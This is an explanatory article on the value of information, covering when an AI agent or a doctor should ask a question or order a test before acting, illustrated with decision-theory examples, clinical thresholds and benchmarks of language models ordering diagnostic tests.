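# Teaching AI models which unknowns matter to a decision

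## What makes an unknown matter to a decision

An AI assistant built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) rarely has every fact about its task. A user who asks it to book a flight may not mention a budget, a preferred airport or whether a late arrival would ruin the trip. The assistant can ask a clarifying question about what the request means or leaves out, or it can go ahead on a guess. This choice has higher stakes when the model works as an agent, taking actions through software tools over many steps, because an agent can delete files or send messages before anyone looks at what it is doing.

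Asking about every unknown takes a person's time and attention, and many of the answers would change nothing. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, offers a way to tell which unknowns are worth asking about. An unknown is decision-relevant if the best action depends on its value, given what else is known, and idle if the best action would be the same whatever its value. The statistician Leonard Savage gave an example of an idle unknown in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). A businessman thinking of buying a property considers the next presidential election relevant, then works out that he would buy whether the Democrat or the Republican won, so he can buy without waiting for the result.

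A relevant fact is not always worth asking about, because it may take a lot of time or money to find out, or may matter only in some very unlikely case. Deciding whether to ask requires a numerical estimate of how much the answer is worth.

### The value of acting now

The calculation starts from the states the world might be in and the actions open to the agent. Each pair of an action and a state has a utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is. The agent's belief, written b, is the probability it assigns to each state.

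Suppose a user tells an agent to free up space on a shared drive, and the agent finds an old project folder. It can delete the folder or archive it, but archiving frees less space. Deleting has a utility of 10 if nobody uses the folder and −90 if somebody does, because that person loses their work. Archiving has a utility of 6 either way. Given what the agent has seen, the chance that somebody uses the folder is 0.1.

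If the agent has to act at once, the best it can do is to take the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by the probabilities. The value of acting now is

V(b) = max over actions a of Σ b(s) · U(a, s), summing over states s.

Deleting has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−90) = 0 and archiving has one of 6, so V(b) = 6 and the agent should archive. More generally, if p is the chance that the folder is in use, deleting is worth 10 − 100p, which is better than archiving only when p is below 0.04.

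### The value of a question

Before acting, the agent can ask whether anyone uses the folder, and it can work out in advance what it would do after each answer. If the answer is no, which has a probability of 0.9, it deletes and gets 10. If the answer is yes, it archives and gets 6. The expected utility of asking first is therefore 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. Acting now has an expected utility of 6, so asking is worth 3.6.

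This difference is the value of information, or VoI: the expected gain in the outcome from choosing after an answer instead of before it, with the cost of asking left out. Write b′ for the belief that results from updating b on an answer. Then

VoI = (expected value of V(b′) over the possible answers) − V(b).

Subtracting whatever the question takes in time, attention, delay or money gives the net value of asking. That amount has to be in the same units as the outcome, so somebody must decide how many points of utility a minute of the user's time is worth. If the amount is 1 point, asking about the folder's use has a net value of 2.6.

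The 3.6 points come entirely from the answer "no". An agent that would archive the folder anyway gains nothing from learning that it is in use. Nine times in ten, the agent learns that the folder is not in use and that it can safely do something better, which gains it 4 points.

By contrast, asking which of two colleagues made the folder has a VoI of 0 if both are equally likely to have made it and equally likely to have left live work in it. Whatever the answer, the chance of use stays at 0.1 and the agent archives the folder, an outcome worth 6. The VoI depends on what else the agent knows. If one colleague's old folders are in use 18% of the time and the other's 2%, learning that the second colleague made the folder would justify deleting it, and the question is worth 1. If the rates are 15% and 5%, the answer is still evidence about use, but the question is worth 0 because both rates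 are above the 4% at which the best action changes. A fact can also be worth nothing alone but something once the agent knows another fact, and calculating the VoI of one question at a time will miss this.

So far, the answers about use have been perfect information, meaning they settle the state. Most real answers are imperfect. If the person who replies is right 90% of the time, whether or not the folder is in use, a "no" lowers the chance of use to about 1.2%, the agent deletes, and the question is worth 2.28. If the person is right only 70% of the time, a "no" lowers the chance to about 4.5%, the agent still archives, and the question is worth nothing. An imperfect answer about the state can't be worth more than perfect information about it.

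*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) credits the concept to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard's article "Information Value Theory" (1966). Raiffa and Schlaifer studied the value of taking a sample before a decision, a problem with the same form as asking a question.

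### Why a free answer never hurts an ideal reasoner

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the underlying theorem to the question of why, if two probabilities for the same event are each correct relative to some body of evidence, we should prefer the one that rests on more evidence. Frank Ramsey worked out an answer in an unpublished note of the 1920s, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and Savage independently proved a version of the theorem in 1954. In the best-known proof, a three-page note from 1967, the statistician I. J. Good showed that making a free observation before choosing never has a lower expected utility than choosing straight away.

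Informally, this is because an agent can always ignore an answer and do what it would have done anyway, which leaves it no worse off on average. If it instead chooses the best action given each answer, it will do as well or better on average.

Acting now means picking one action to cover every possible answer, while asking first allows a different action for each answer. In the folder case, the "unused" state contributes 9 (0.9 × 10) to the expected utility of deleting and 5.4 to that of archiving. The "in use" state contributes −9 and 0.6 respectively. The totals are 0 for deleting and 6 for archiving, so acting now yields at most 6. Asking first yields 9.6, because we can delete the folder if it is unused (9) and archive it if it is in use (0.6). Good's algebra relies on the fact that a sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums.

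There is also a geometric proof, which plots expected utility against p, the chance that the folder is in use. Archiving is a flat line at 6, and deleting is a line that falls from 10 at p = 0 to −90 at p = 1. V is the higher of the two lines at each p, so it falls from 10 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.04 and stays at 6 after that. The maximum of a set of straight lines is convex, which means that a straight line joining two points on it never passes below it. A perfect answer moves p to 0 or 1, where V is 10 or 6, and the expected utility of asking lies on the line between those two end points. At p = 0.1 that line is at 9.6 and V is at 6, so the VoI, which is the vertical gap between them, is 3.6.

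This is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function's values is at least its value at the average. The inequality applies because an ideal reasoner's possible beliefs after the answer must average to its belief before it (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1). *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) gives the same argument for any decision problem in which V is finite. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, adds that the gap is zero only if every answer leads to the same act or the agent is already certain what the answer will be.

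Skyrms also states the proof's assumptions. One is that finding out does not change the thing in question. He illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When Abbott asks if he is sure it is dry, Costello says he lit it a little while ago to make sure. The agent must also expect to update correctly on the answer and then choose the best action. Someone who updates on the opposite of what they learn, or who reliably picks the worst option afterwards, has no reason to want the information. The guarantee also fails in some games. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) attributes this to cases where the actions themselves change the probabilities of the states, so that knowing more can leave a player worse off.

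For language models, the main concern is the assumption that the agent updates correctly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that an agent gains nothing from any answer if it does the same thing whatever it hears. An agent that misreads a reply can end up worse off than if it had never asked.

### Bits of uncertainty and points of utility

Another way to choose questions is to pick the one that removes the most uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit, and a state with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has about 0.47. A question's expected information gain (EIG) is how much its answer is expected to reduce entropy, whether or not the answer affects any action. The statistician Dennis Lindley introduced this measure in 1956 for experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world".

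EIG and VoI rank the two folder questions in opposite orders. Asking who made the folder gives a full bit of information but is worth 0, while asking whether it is in use gives less than half a bit and is worth 3.6. Counting only bits about use helps, because the maker's name has nothing to do with the decision, but the two measures still peak at different probabilities. EIG is greatest when the agent is most unsure of the state, and VoI is greatest when it is indifferent between the two actions. At p = 0.5, the question about use gives a full bit and is worth 2. At p = 0.04, it gives only 0.24 bits but is worth 3.84, its highest possible value.

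*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves that one question can yield more information than another but have an arbitrarily small fraction of its decision value, even when both bear directly on the best decision. An agent has to guess two independent bits, one fair and one that comes up 1 a tenth of the time. If the penalty for a wrong guess about the fair bit is a hundredth of the penalty for the biased one, revealing the fair bit yields 1 bit of information, compared with 0.47 for the biased bit, but has only a twentieth of the decision value. Reducing the penalty for the fair bit further can make that fraction as small as one likes.

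VoI and EIG are equal when the task is to state probabilities and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues reach the same equivalence by replacing the task's reward with the logarithm of the agent's own belief. EIG is therefore the value of information for a prediction task, and it misleads only when it is used as the value of information for some other task.

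Tuisov also proves that if the worst possible loss is bounded and depends only on the unknown in question, an answer that carries very little information about that unknown cannot be worth much. Its value is at most the maximum loss times the square root of half the information, measured in natural units instead of bits. This limit is loose in the folder example. The worst mistake, deleting a folder in use when archiving would have been better, loses 96, so the limit is about 39, but the question is worth only 3.6. A low EIG can therefore rule out some questions, but a high EIG doesn't show that a question is worth asking.

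### Stakes, reversibility and the price of a question

Suppose the drive has a recycle bin, so the agent can undo a deletion. The utility of deleting a folder that will be used then rises from −90 to 0. Deleting now has an expected utility of 9 and archiving still has 6, so V(b) rises to 9. Asking first yields 9.6 as before, so the question is worth only 0.6. If asking lowers utility by 1, the agent should delete the folder without asking, even though the chance of use is still 0.1 and the answer would still reduce its uncertainty by 0.47 bits. A user who can easily correct the assistant afterwards has much the same effect, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include this possibility in their account of when to ask.

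Higher stakes do not always make a question more valuable. As the loss from deleting a folder in use rises from 0 to 30, the question's value rises from 0.6 to 3.6. It stays at 3.6 for larger losses, such as 90 or 900, because the agent would then archive the folder if it couldn't ask. A safe fallback limits what asking can add. If the only alternative to deleting were to leave the folder alone, for a utility of 0, the question would be worth 9 at a loss of 90 or 900.

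With a cost of 1 per question, the example contains three kinds of unknown:

- Who made the folder is idle. Its VoI is 0, and any cost at all is too much.
- Whether the folder is in use, when the agent can undo a deletion, is relevant but not worth asking about. The two answers call for different actions, but the expected gain of 0.6 is less than the cost.
- Whether the folder is in use, when deletion is permanent, is worth asking about, since 3.6 exceeds 1.

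Over-asking means asking a question when the answer is worth less than the trouble of asking. An agent that asks who made the folder wastes 1 point, and an agent that asks about use when it has a recycle bin wastes 0.4. Under-asking means acting on a guess when a question would have been worth the trouble. When deletion is permanent, an agent that deletes without asking scores 8.6 points lower on average than one that asks first. An agent that archives without asking scores 2.6 points lower, and this mistake is harder to notice because nobody loses any work and the only sign is that the drive is fuller than necessary.

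*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a simpler criterion that uses no probabilities or costs. The model should act if some action is acceptable under every possibility still open, and ask if each possibility has an acceptable action but no single action suits them all. If the request is impossible, the model should propose the smallest permitted change to its constraints. For example, a group choosing an apartment need not say how it ranks two of its options if the same apartment comes out best under either ranking. This criterion identifies exactly which unknowns cannot affect the decision, but it doesn't separate out those that could affect it and still aren't worth asking about. If only the best action counts as acceptable, the agent would have to ask about the folder even if the chance that anyone uses it were one in a million.

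On 4,320 such tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right choice 92.6% of the time. Of its 321 wrong or unreadable decisions, 303 came in cases where it already had enough information to act. These cases make up half of the test, so it failed on about 14% of them and under 1% of the rest. The way the task specified the reply caused some of these failures. In a separate comparison on matched pairs of tasks, spelling out the required format raised the share of pairs with both decisions right from 76.7% to 98.3%, so the 14% is a poor guide to how often the model would ask for information it didn't need under other instructions.

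### Why confidence alone cannot sort the unknowns

Whether a model should ask a question depends on more than how unsure it is. Calculating VoI requires accurate probabilities, so it helps if the model's confidence score is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the statements to which it gives 90% are true. But the calculation also requires the utilities, the reliability of the answer and the drawbacks of asking, which a confidence score does not include.

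In the folder example the agent is 90% confident that nobody uses the folder and 50% confident about who made it, and both figures can be perfectly calibrated. A rule that asks whenever confidence falls below 80% would have it ask about the maker and stay silent about the use. No other cut-off repairs the rule, since the same 90% goes with very different values:

| Question | Confidence before asking | EIG (bits) | VoI | At a cost of 1 |
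|---|---|---|---|---|
| In use? Deletion permanent, answer always right | 90% | 0.47 | 3.6 | Ask |
| In use? Deletion permanent, answer right 90% of the time | 90% | 0.21 | 2.28 | Ask |
| In use? Deletion permanent, answer right 70% of the time | 90% | 0.04 | 0 | Act |
| In use? Deletion reversible, answer always right | 90% | 0.47 | 0.6 | Act |
| Which colleague made it? | 50% | 1 | 0 | Act |

A confidence threshold does work for the narrower choice of whether to answer or abstain, as long as it changes with the stakes. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and abstaining earns nothing, so a model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds τ. The folder example has similar thresholds. If deletion is permanent, deleting the folder is better than archiving it when the agent is more than 96% confident that the folder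 is unused. If the agent can undo the deletion, the threshold is 60%. An agent that is 90% confident should therefore archive the folder if deletion is permanent and delete it if not. However, these thresholds don't measure whether it is worth finding out more, and abstaining is not the same as asking.

The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) extends the point to tasks with many steps. Two runs may be equally likely to fail, but opening the wrong file is easy to reverse, while sending an email to the wrong person may not be. The survey therefore recommends comparing the expected utility of intervening with that of letting the agent continue, instead of intervening whenever the risk exceeds a fixed threshold.

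Models do not always adjust to the stakes without help. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or abstain on exam questions and told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged up to 100 times the reward for a right one. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. The models, all from 2025, still answered almost every question, and telling them to use their confidence in deciding made almost no difference. On the hardest exam, applying the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence raised the scores of all ten models, but they stayed below zero, the score for never answering. Their stated confidence was therefore also much too high.

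*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that the confidence of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, predicted when it would abstain. The effect was about ten times as large as that of any rival explanation, such as the difficulty of the question. This result is compatible with that of Wang and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. The GPT-4o study derived confidence from the model's output probabilities, while Wang and colleagues used the figures that models stated in words. A model can also abstain more often as it becomes less sure, yet keep the same cut-off whether the penalty for a mistake is a tenth of a point or a hundred points.

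## Medical tests that cannot change the treatment

Whenever doctors consider a test, they choose between gathering more information and acting on what they already know. Blood tests and scans cost money and can delay treatment, and some carry a risk of injury, so a test that cannot change the treatment can leave a patient worse off.

### Two thresholds for a test

*The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) considers a doctor who suspects a disease and has three options: withhold treatment, treat at once, or run a test and let the result decide. The paper derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability is below the testing threshold, treat without testing if it is above the higher test-treatment threshold, and test only if it is between the two.

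To derive them, let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. Treatment gives a patient who has it a benefit B and does a patient who doesn't have it a harm H. If withholding treatment counts as 0, treating at once is worth

pB − (1 − p)H.

Without a test, the doctor should therefore treat when p is above H / (B + H). If B is 20 and H is 5, this threshold is 20%.

A test's sensitivity, Se, is the share of patients with the disease who test positive, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of patients without it who test negative. Write T for the cost of the test to the patient, including any risk, in the same units as B and H. Testing first and treating only if the result is positive is worth

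p · Se · B − (1 − p)(1 − Sp)H − T.

The first term is the benefit to sick patients whom the test catches, and the second is the harm to healthy patients with a false positive. The testing threshold is the value of p at which the whole expression equals 0, the value of withholding treatment:

p = [(1 − Sp)H + T] / [Se · B + (1 − Sp)H].

The test-treatment threshold is the value of p at which it equals the value of treating at once:

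p = [Sp · H − T] / [Sp · H + (1 − Se)B].

If sensitivity and specificity are both 90% and T is 0.5, the thresholds are 5.4% and 61.5%.

Suppose a patient has an 80% chance of disease. A positive test result would raise it to 97%, and a negative one would lower it to 31%. Both figures are above the 20% threshold for treatment, so the doctor would treat the patient either way and the test has no value for this decision. For a patient who starts at 20%, a positive result would raise the chance to 69% and a negative one would lower it to 2.7%. The doctor would treat this patient after a positive result but not after a negative one, so the test has a value of information of 3.2 before subtracting its cost. The expected information gain is nevertheless 0.36 bits for both patients.

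If the test were free, the thresholds would be 2.7% and 69.2%. Outside that range, no result can move the chance of disease across the 20% line. Between 2.7% and 5.4%, and between 61.5% and 69.2%, a result could change the treatment, but the expected gain is smaller than the test's cost of 0.5. If the test cost more than 3.2, it would not be worth doing for any patient.

A more accurate test is worth doing over a wider range of probabilities, but the range still has an upper limit. For a test that is never wrong, the thresholds are T/B and 1 − T/H, or 2.5% and 90%. A doctor who is 95% sure of the disease should skip even this test. It would spare one patient in 20 a needless treatment, an average benefit of 0.25 per patient tested, which is half of T.

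### The problem of the three made-up diseases

In *Heuristics and biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Baron, Beattie and Hershey (1988) gave people a problem in which a test cannot affect the treatment. A patient's symptoms and history suggest a disease called globoma, with a probability of about 80%. If it isn't globoma, it is either popitis or flapemia. Each disease has its own treatment, which does nothing for the other two. A test called the ET scan is always positive for popitis, always negative for flapemia, and equally likely to be positive or negative for globoma. Participants were asked whether the doctor should do the ET scan if it is the only test available.

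Many participants said yes, even if the scan was costly. To see why the scan is useless, suppose the two rarer diseases are equally likely, so the probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Of 100 such patients, 80 have globoma, and 40 of those test positive, along with the 10 who have popitis. So 40 of the 50 patients who test positive have globoma, which is still 80%. The same is true of the 50 who test negative. The doctor will treat globoma whatever the result, so 80 of the 100 patients get the right treatment with or without the scan.

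The scan is still informative. Entropy is 0.92 bits before it and 0.72 bits after either result, so the expected information gain is 0.2 bits. All of this gain is about which of the two rare diseases the patient has if the disease is not globoma. An assistant that chose tests by information gain alone would order the scan for the same reason the participants did.

The problem omits how the remaining 20% is split between popitis and flapemia, but the split does not affect the answer. Even if popitis accounted for all of it, the probability of globoma after a positive result would still be 67%.

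The answer depends on the three diseases being about equally serious. If curing popitis were worth more than four times as much as curing globoma, a positive scan would make the popitis treatment the better choice, because a 20% chance of the larger gain would outweigh an 80% chance of the smaller one. If it were worth eight times as much, and curing globoma counted as 1, treating at once would have an expected value of 0.8. Scanning first would have an expected value of 1.6 after a positive result and 0.8 after a negative one, or 1.2 on average, so the scan would add 0.4. A participant who assumed popitis was deadly could reasonably have asked for the scan.

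If the globoma treatment fails, the scan would determine which of the other two treatments to use. Unless a delay is dangerous, the doctor can wait until then to do the scan, which spares the 80 patients in 100 who never need it.

### How useless information sways a choice

The ET scan wastes money and could also affect the doctor's decision, even though the doctor can ignore the result. Bastardi and Shafir (1998) found in *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information* that people who seek out useless information often go on to act on it.

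In one experiment, students imagined choosing a course. One group learned that a less popular professor would teach it, and 82% decided to register. In a separate group, everyone registered when the excellent professor was teaching. The professor's identity should therefore have made no difference to at least four students in five. A third group heard that the excellent professor might be on leave and that they could find out the next day, and 56% chose to wait. When they learned that the less popular professor would be teaching, nearly half of those who had waited decided against the course. In total, 29% of the third group turned it down, compared with 18% of those who had known from the start.

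The effect was larger when the participants played loan officers. When told that an applicant had an unpaid debt of $5,000, 71% rejected the mortgage application, and 92% rejected it when the debt was $25,000. Most people should therefore have rejected it without finding out which figure was right, but 75% of those who didn't know which it was chose to wait. After learning that the debt was $5,000, 72% of those who had waited approved the loan. When the other possible figure was $1,000 instead of $25,000, only 29% of those who had waited approved the loan after learning that the debt was $5,000. People apparently took their having waited as a sign that the answer mattered, so they tended to approve the loan if the debt was the smaller of the two possible figures and reject it if the debt was the larger.

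Another possible explanation is that participants thought the uncertain fact was important because the researcher mentioned it. Bastardi and Shafir tested this with a choice about buying a CD player on sale when the buyer's amplifier also needed a $90 repair. Among people who knew about the repair from the start, 91% bought the player. When the story mentioned the uncertainty and then resolved it before asking for a decision, 75% did. When participants could choose whether to wait for the answer, a total of 55% bought it. The wording therefore explains only part of the drop.

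In another version, the option to wait included a note that the shops had already closed for the day. About as many people waited, but 74% of them then bought the player, compared with 42% of those who had waited to find out about the repair. The delay itself evidently did not change people's minds.

These were hypothetical choices by students. Princeton University describes a hypothetical medical version by Shafir, in which dialysis nurses said whether they would donate a kidney to a relative. Of those who first decided to have a compatibility test, 65% were willing to donate, compared with 44% of those who knew from the start they were suitable donors.

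Good's proof that free information never hurts assumes that the agent will choose the best action once it has the answer. In the experiments, people with the same facts chose differently depending on how they had learned them, so some must have chosen badly by their own standards, although the experiments do not establish which choice was best. For people like this, asking a question that should not affect the decision can lead to a worse choice, even when the answer is free.

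Information can also be valuable apart from any decision. Bastardi and Shafir acknowledge this by distinguishing "relevant" information, which may make one option look better or the person happier, from "instrumental" information, which can change the choice. Someone who will go fishing in any weather may still like to know whether it will rain, and may use the forecast to decide whether to take a coat. A patient may want a name for an illness, or may need a prognosis to plan the next year, even if the treatment is the same.

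Decision theory can accommodate this by counting peace of mind as part of the outcome, or by including the patient's other decisions. The benefit then has to be large enough to justify the test. In the three-disease problem, the scan leaves the chance of globoma at 80% and moves the chance of popitis from 10% to either 0 or 20%. It would reassure patients overall only if the relief after a negative result outweighed the added worry after a positive one, and the two would cancel out on average if fear of popitis were proportional to its probability. Reassurance also doesn't explain why the students who waited went on to make a different choice.

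### Language models that order tests at a price

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft AI, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which a doctor or a language model decides which tests to order. It uses 304 consecutive cases, published between 2017 and 2025, from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series that presents difficult diagnoses for teaching. Each case begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or model can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis.

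A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it. At first it replied "Not Available" to requests for tests that the published case did not mention, but this revealed which lines of inquiry did not lead to the diagnosis. The team therefore had it make up results consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as potential problems and found none that leaked the diagnosis.

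Nori and colleagues priced each test by matching it to a standard US billing code and looking up the code in a large health system's 2023 price list. This worked for over 98% of the tests, and a language model estimated the other prices. Each patient visit cost $300, and the player could ask any number of questions during a visit, which lasted until they ordered a test. The benchmark therefore adds little penalty for unnecessary questions, unlike unnecessary tests.

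The comparison group was 21 physicians from the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. The team also built a system called MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, the second picks the tests that best distinguish between them, and the third looks for evidence against the top-ranked disease. The fourth argues for cheaper alternatives and vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to reveal much, and the fifth checks the panel's work. The table gives results for the physicians, for two OpenAI models with a simple prompt, and for three versions of the panel running on one of those models, o3.

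| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Mean cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians' score is a poor guide to how well doctors handle such cases in practice. All 21 physicians were generalists, who would normally refer patients like these to a specialist, and the team barred them from using search engines in case they found the published answers. They saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the table's figures for the AI systems cover all 304. The AI systems tended to do slightly better on those 56 cases than on the full set, so the difference in cases does not explain the gap between their scores and the physicians'.

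With o3, the panel mainly saved money. The fall in cost was statistically significant, but the gain in accuracy from 78.6% to 81.9% was not. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. Plain o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitizer before ordering anything, confirmed the answer with a targeted blood test, and reached the right diagnosis at a cost of $795.

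Nori and colleagues suggest that plain o3 lacked "a theory of information value" and ordered tests that were merely reasonable. However, its $7,850 bill is weak evidence about whether it could have weighed a test against its price, because the simple prompt never mentioned cost. The prompt told o3 to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, and o3 did so.

### Newer tests on emergency patients

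Even the newest models in that study date from 2025. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) moved the task to ordinary hospital records and told the models the price of each test. It uses 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain at a Boston hospital, with causes ranging from sore muscles to heart attacks. The model starts with what the staff knew when the patient arrived, then orders examinations, blood tests and scans, with results taken from the patient's record. If the staff never did a test that the model orders, the model is told that no result exists and is still charged for the test.

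Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, attempted 400 of these cases. Spending more on tests was not associated with better diagnoses. The most accurate model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, was right about half the time. When the models worked from text alone, its median cost was $105 per patient, compared with medians of $326 to $425 for the other nine.

Wu and colleagues also ran each model with only the arrival information and with the full record at once. The difference between these two scores measures how much the evidence helps a model that does not have to choose it. When the models chose their own tests, most achieved between two fifths and four fifths of that gain. In 45% of the failed cases, the same model also failed with the full record, so poor choices of test were not the only problem.

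The models ordered some tests too often and others too rarely. Some kept reordering a missing test after learning that it had no result. When one medical model, Hulu-Med-30A3, ran out of its 20 steps, it had used two thirds of them on these repeat orders. When models missed a heart attack, they had typically looked at only about one of the three available readings of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Troponin can take time to rise, so a later reading may change the diagnosis. Models also tended to treat a normal troponin reading as ruling out danger, so they never ordered the scan that would have revealed a blood clot in the lung or a tear in the aorta.

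Four Chinese emergency physicians scored lower than most of the models on 307 of the cases and spent $613 per patient, compared with $105 for Qwen3.8-27B. Wu and colleagues attribute the spending to defensive medicine, the habit of ordering tests as protection against blame. The comparison is rough because the physicians read machine-translated records from another country's health system and each saw different patients.

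Other recent results differ on whether a panel saves money. In *CDPR* (2026), groups of models that deliberated over each step tended to request extra tests for confirmation, which raised the bill. A single small model trained with rewards that took cost into account had the best average accuracy and the lowest average test cost. On the hardest set of cases, however, it got 30.1% right, compared with 34.2% for a larger model that ordered more tests. MAI-DxO may have avoided the extra spending because one of its five roles is to object to expensive tests. It remains a standard baseline, including in *GraphDx* (2026). *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) has its model choose from a fixed hierarchy of evidence types, on the grounds that clinicians find free-form test requests harder to audit.

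### Credit for the name of a disease

The doctor in Pauker and Kassirer's analysis has to choose a treatment, but in both benchmarks the task ends with a diagnosis. A language model compares that diagnosis with the recorded one and grades it on a five-point scale, where a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

The graders take treatment into account to some extent. Nori and colleagues set the pass mark at 4 because the patient's care would be largely the same above it. An answer of "bacterial endocarditis", an infection of the heart's lining, can therefore pass without naming the species of bacterium. But a test that identifies the disease can still earn credit without changing care. In Wu and colleagues' scheme, a wrong diagnosis that requires similar emergency care gets a 2 and counts as incorrect.

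Suppose a patient has one of two equally likely diseases, both treated the same way, and a $500 test can tell them apart. The test raises the chance of a correct diagnosis from 50% to 100%, so a model scored on diagnostic accuracy should order it. A doctor using the thresholds would not order it unless the diagnosis mattered for some other reason.

Skipping a test that could change the treatment is more dangerous than ordering one that cannot. If a patient has a 95% chance of muscle pain and a 5% chance of a torn aorta, a model that answers "muscle pain" without testing is right 95% of the time, and a perfect scan can add only five percentage points to its accuracy. The scan would add the same five points if the rarer disease were mild, so accuracy gives the model no extra reason to look for the tear. Wu and colleagues partly correct for this by separately measuring how often a model misses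 conditions that need urgent treatment. Qwen3.8-27B had the best overall score but missed 30.2% of these conditions. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with a slightly lower score and a median cost of $374, missed 24.5%, the lowest rate among the models tested.

Systems built for diagnosis tend to choose tests in a similar way. The test-picker in MAI-DxO chooses tests that best distinguish between the leading diseases, which is closer to information gain than to the value of information. The method in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025) weighs each test's expected reduction in uncertainty against its cost, and stops when it is confident enough that the probability of disease is above or below 50%. That threshold suits a treatment decision only if treating a healthy patient does as much harm as treating a sick one does good. With the benefit of 20 and harm of 5 used earlier, the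 threshold should be 20%.

Reporting accuracy and cost side by side also does not show how much a correct diagnosis is worth. Moving from the budgeted version of MAI-DxO to the combined panels costs an extra $4,788 per case and yields 5.6 more correct diagnoses per 100 cases, or about $85,000 per additional correct diagnosis. That could be a bargain if the diagnosis leads to a cure or a waste if the treatment stays the same, but the benchmark does not record what the diagnosis led to.

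None of the 304 journal cases involves a healthy person or a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often a system finds a disease that isn't there. The chest-pain cases include harmless causes, but all the patients were ill enough for the hospital to admit them. Neither set includes the many people whom a doctor would rightly send home without further tests.

A benchmark could score treatment directly by asking the model how it would treat the patient before and after each result. A change of plan would not be enough to show that the test was worthwhile, since Bastardi and Shafir's loan officers also changed their plans. The benchmark would also need to check how the same model treats the patient when it has the result from the start.

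## Games and puzzles that compare people's questions with models' questions

The diagnosis benchmarks could not measure the value of a test, which is easier to do in games. Researchers who write the rules can list the possible hidden states, work out what each answer implies, and check whether a player's next move makes good use of that answer. They can also give people and language models the same game.

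### Collaborative Battleship

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) turns the board game Battleship into a game for two partners. Four ships, each two to five tiles long, are hidden on a grid of 64 tiles. The Captain sees only the tiles uncovered so far, and on each turn either shoots at a tile or asks a question. The Spotter sees the whole board but can answer only yes or no, so the Captain can't just ask where all the ships are. The Captain can ask up to 15 questions, and the team wins if it sinks every ship within 40 shots.

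The team collected 126 games from 42 people, who played in pairs and took turns as Captain. Each hit added 20 cents to their pay and each miss took away 10 cents, but questions were free. Even so, Captains used an average of 8.2 of their 15 questions. Pairs who asked more questions tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.68. Many people therefore probably asked too few, unless saving time mattered more to them than a higher score.

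To score a question, a language model translates it into a short program that returns yes or no for any board. The researchers run this program on a large sample of boards that fit what the Captain has seen, each weighted by how well it fits the earlier answers. Let p be the weighted share of boards on which the answer is yes, and let ε be the chance that the Spotter gets an answer wrong, which they set at 0.1. The expected information gain is then

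EIG = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε),

where H(x) is the entropy, in bits, of a yes-or-no event with probability x. The first term is the uncertainty about what the Spotter will reply, and the second is the part of it that comes from the Spotter's mistakes. A question that splits the boards evenly scores 0.53 bits, the maximum. A question with a yes on one board in ten scores 0.21, and a question whose answer the Captain could already work out scores 0.

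Grand and colleagues used the same sample of boards to build three aids for a model playing Captain:

- The question aid has the model propose up to ten questions and asks the one with the highest EIG.
- The shot aid fires at the tile most likely to contain a ship, given all the answers so far.
- The timing aid decides whether to ask or shoot by looking one turn ahead. It asks if the expected chance of a hit after the answer, multiplied by 0.95, is higher than the chance of a hit now.

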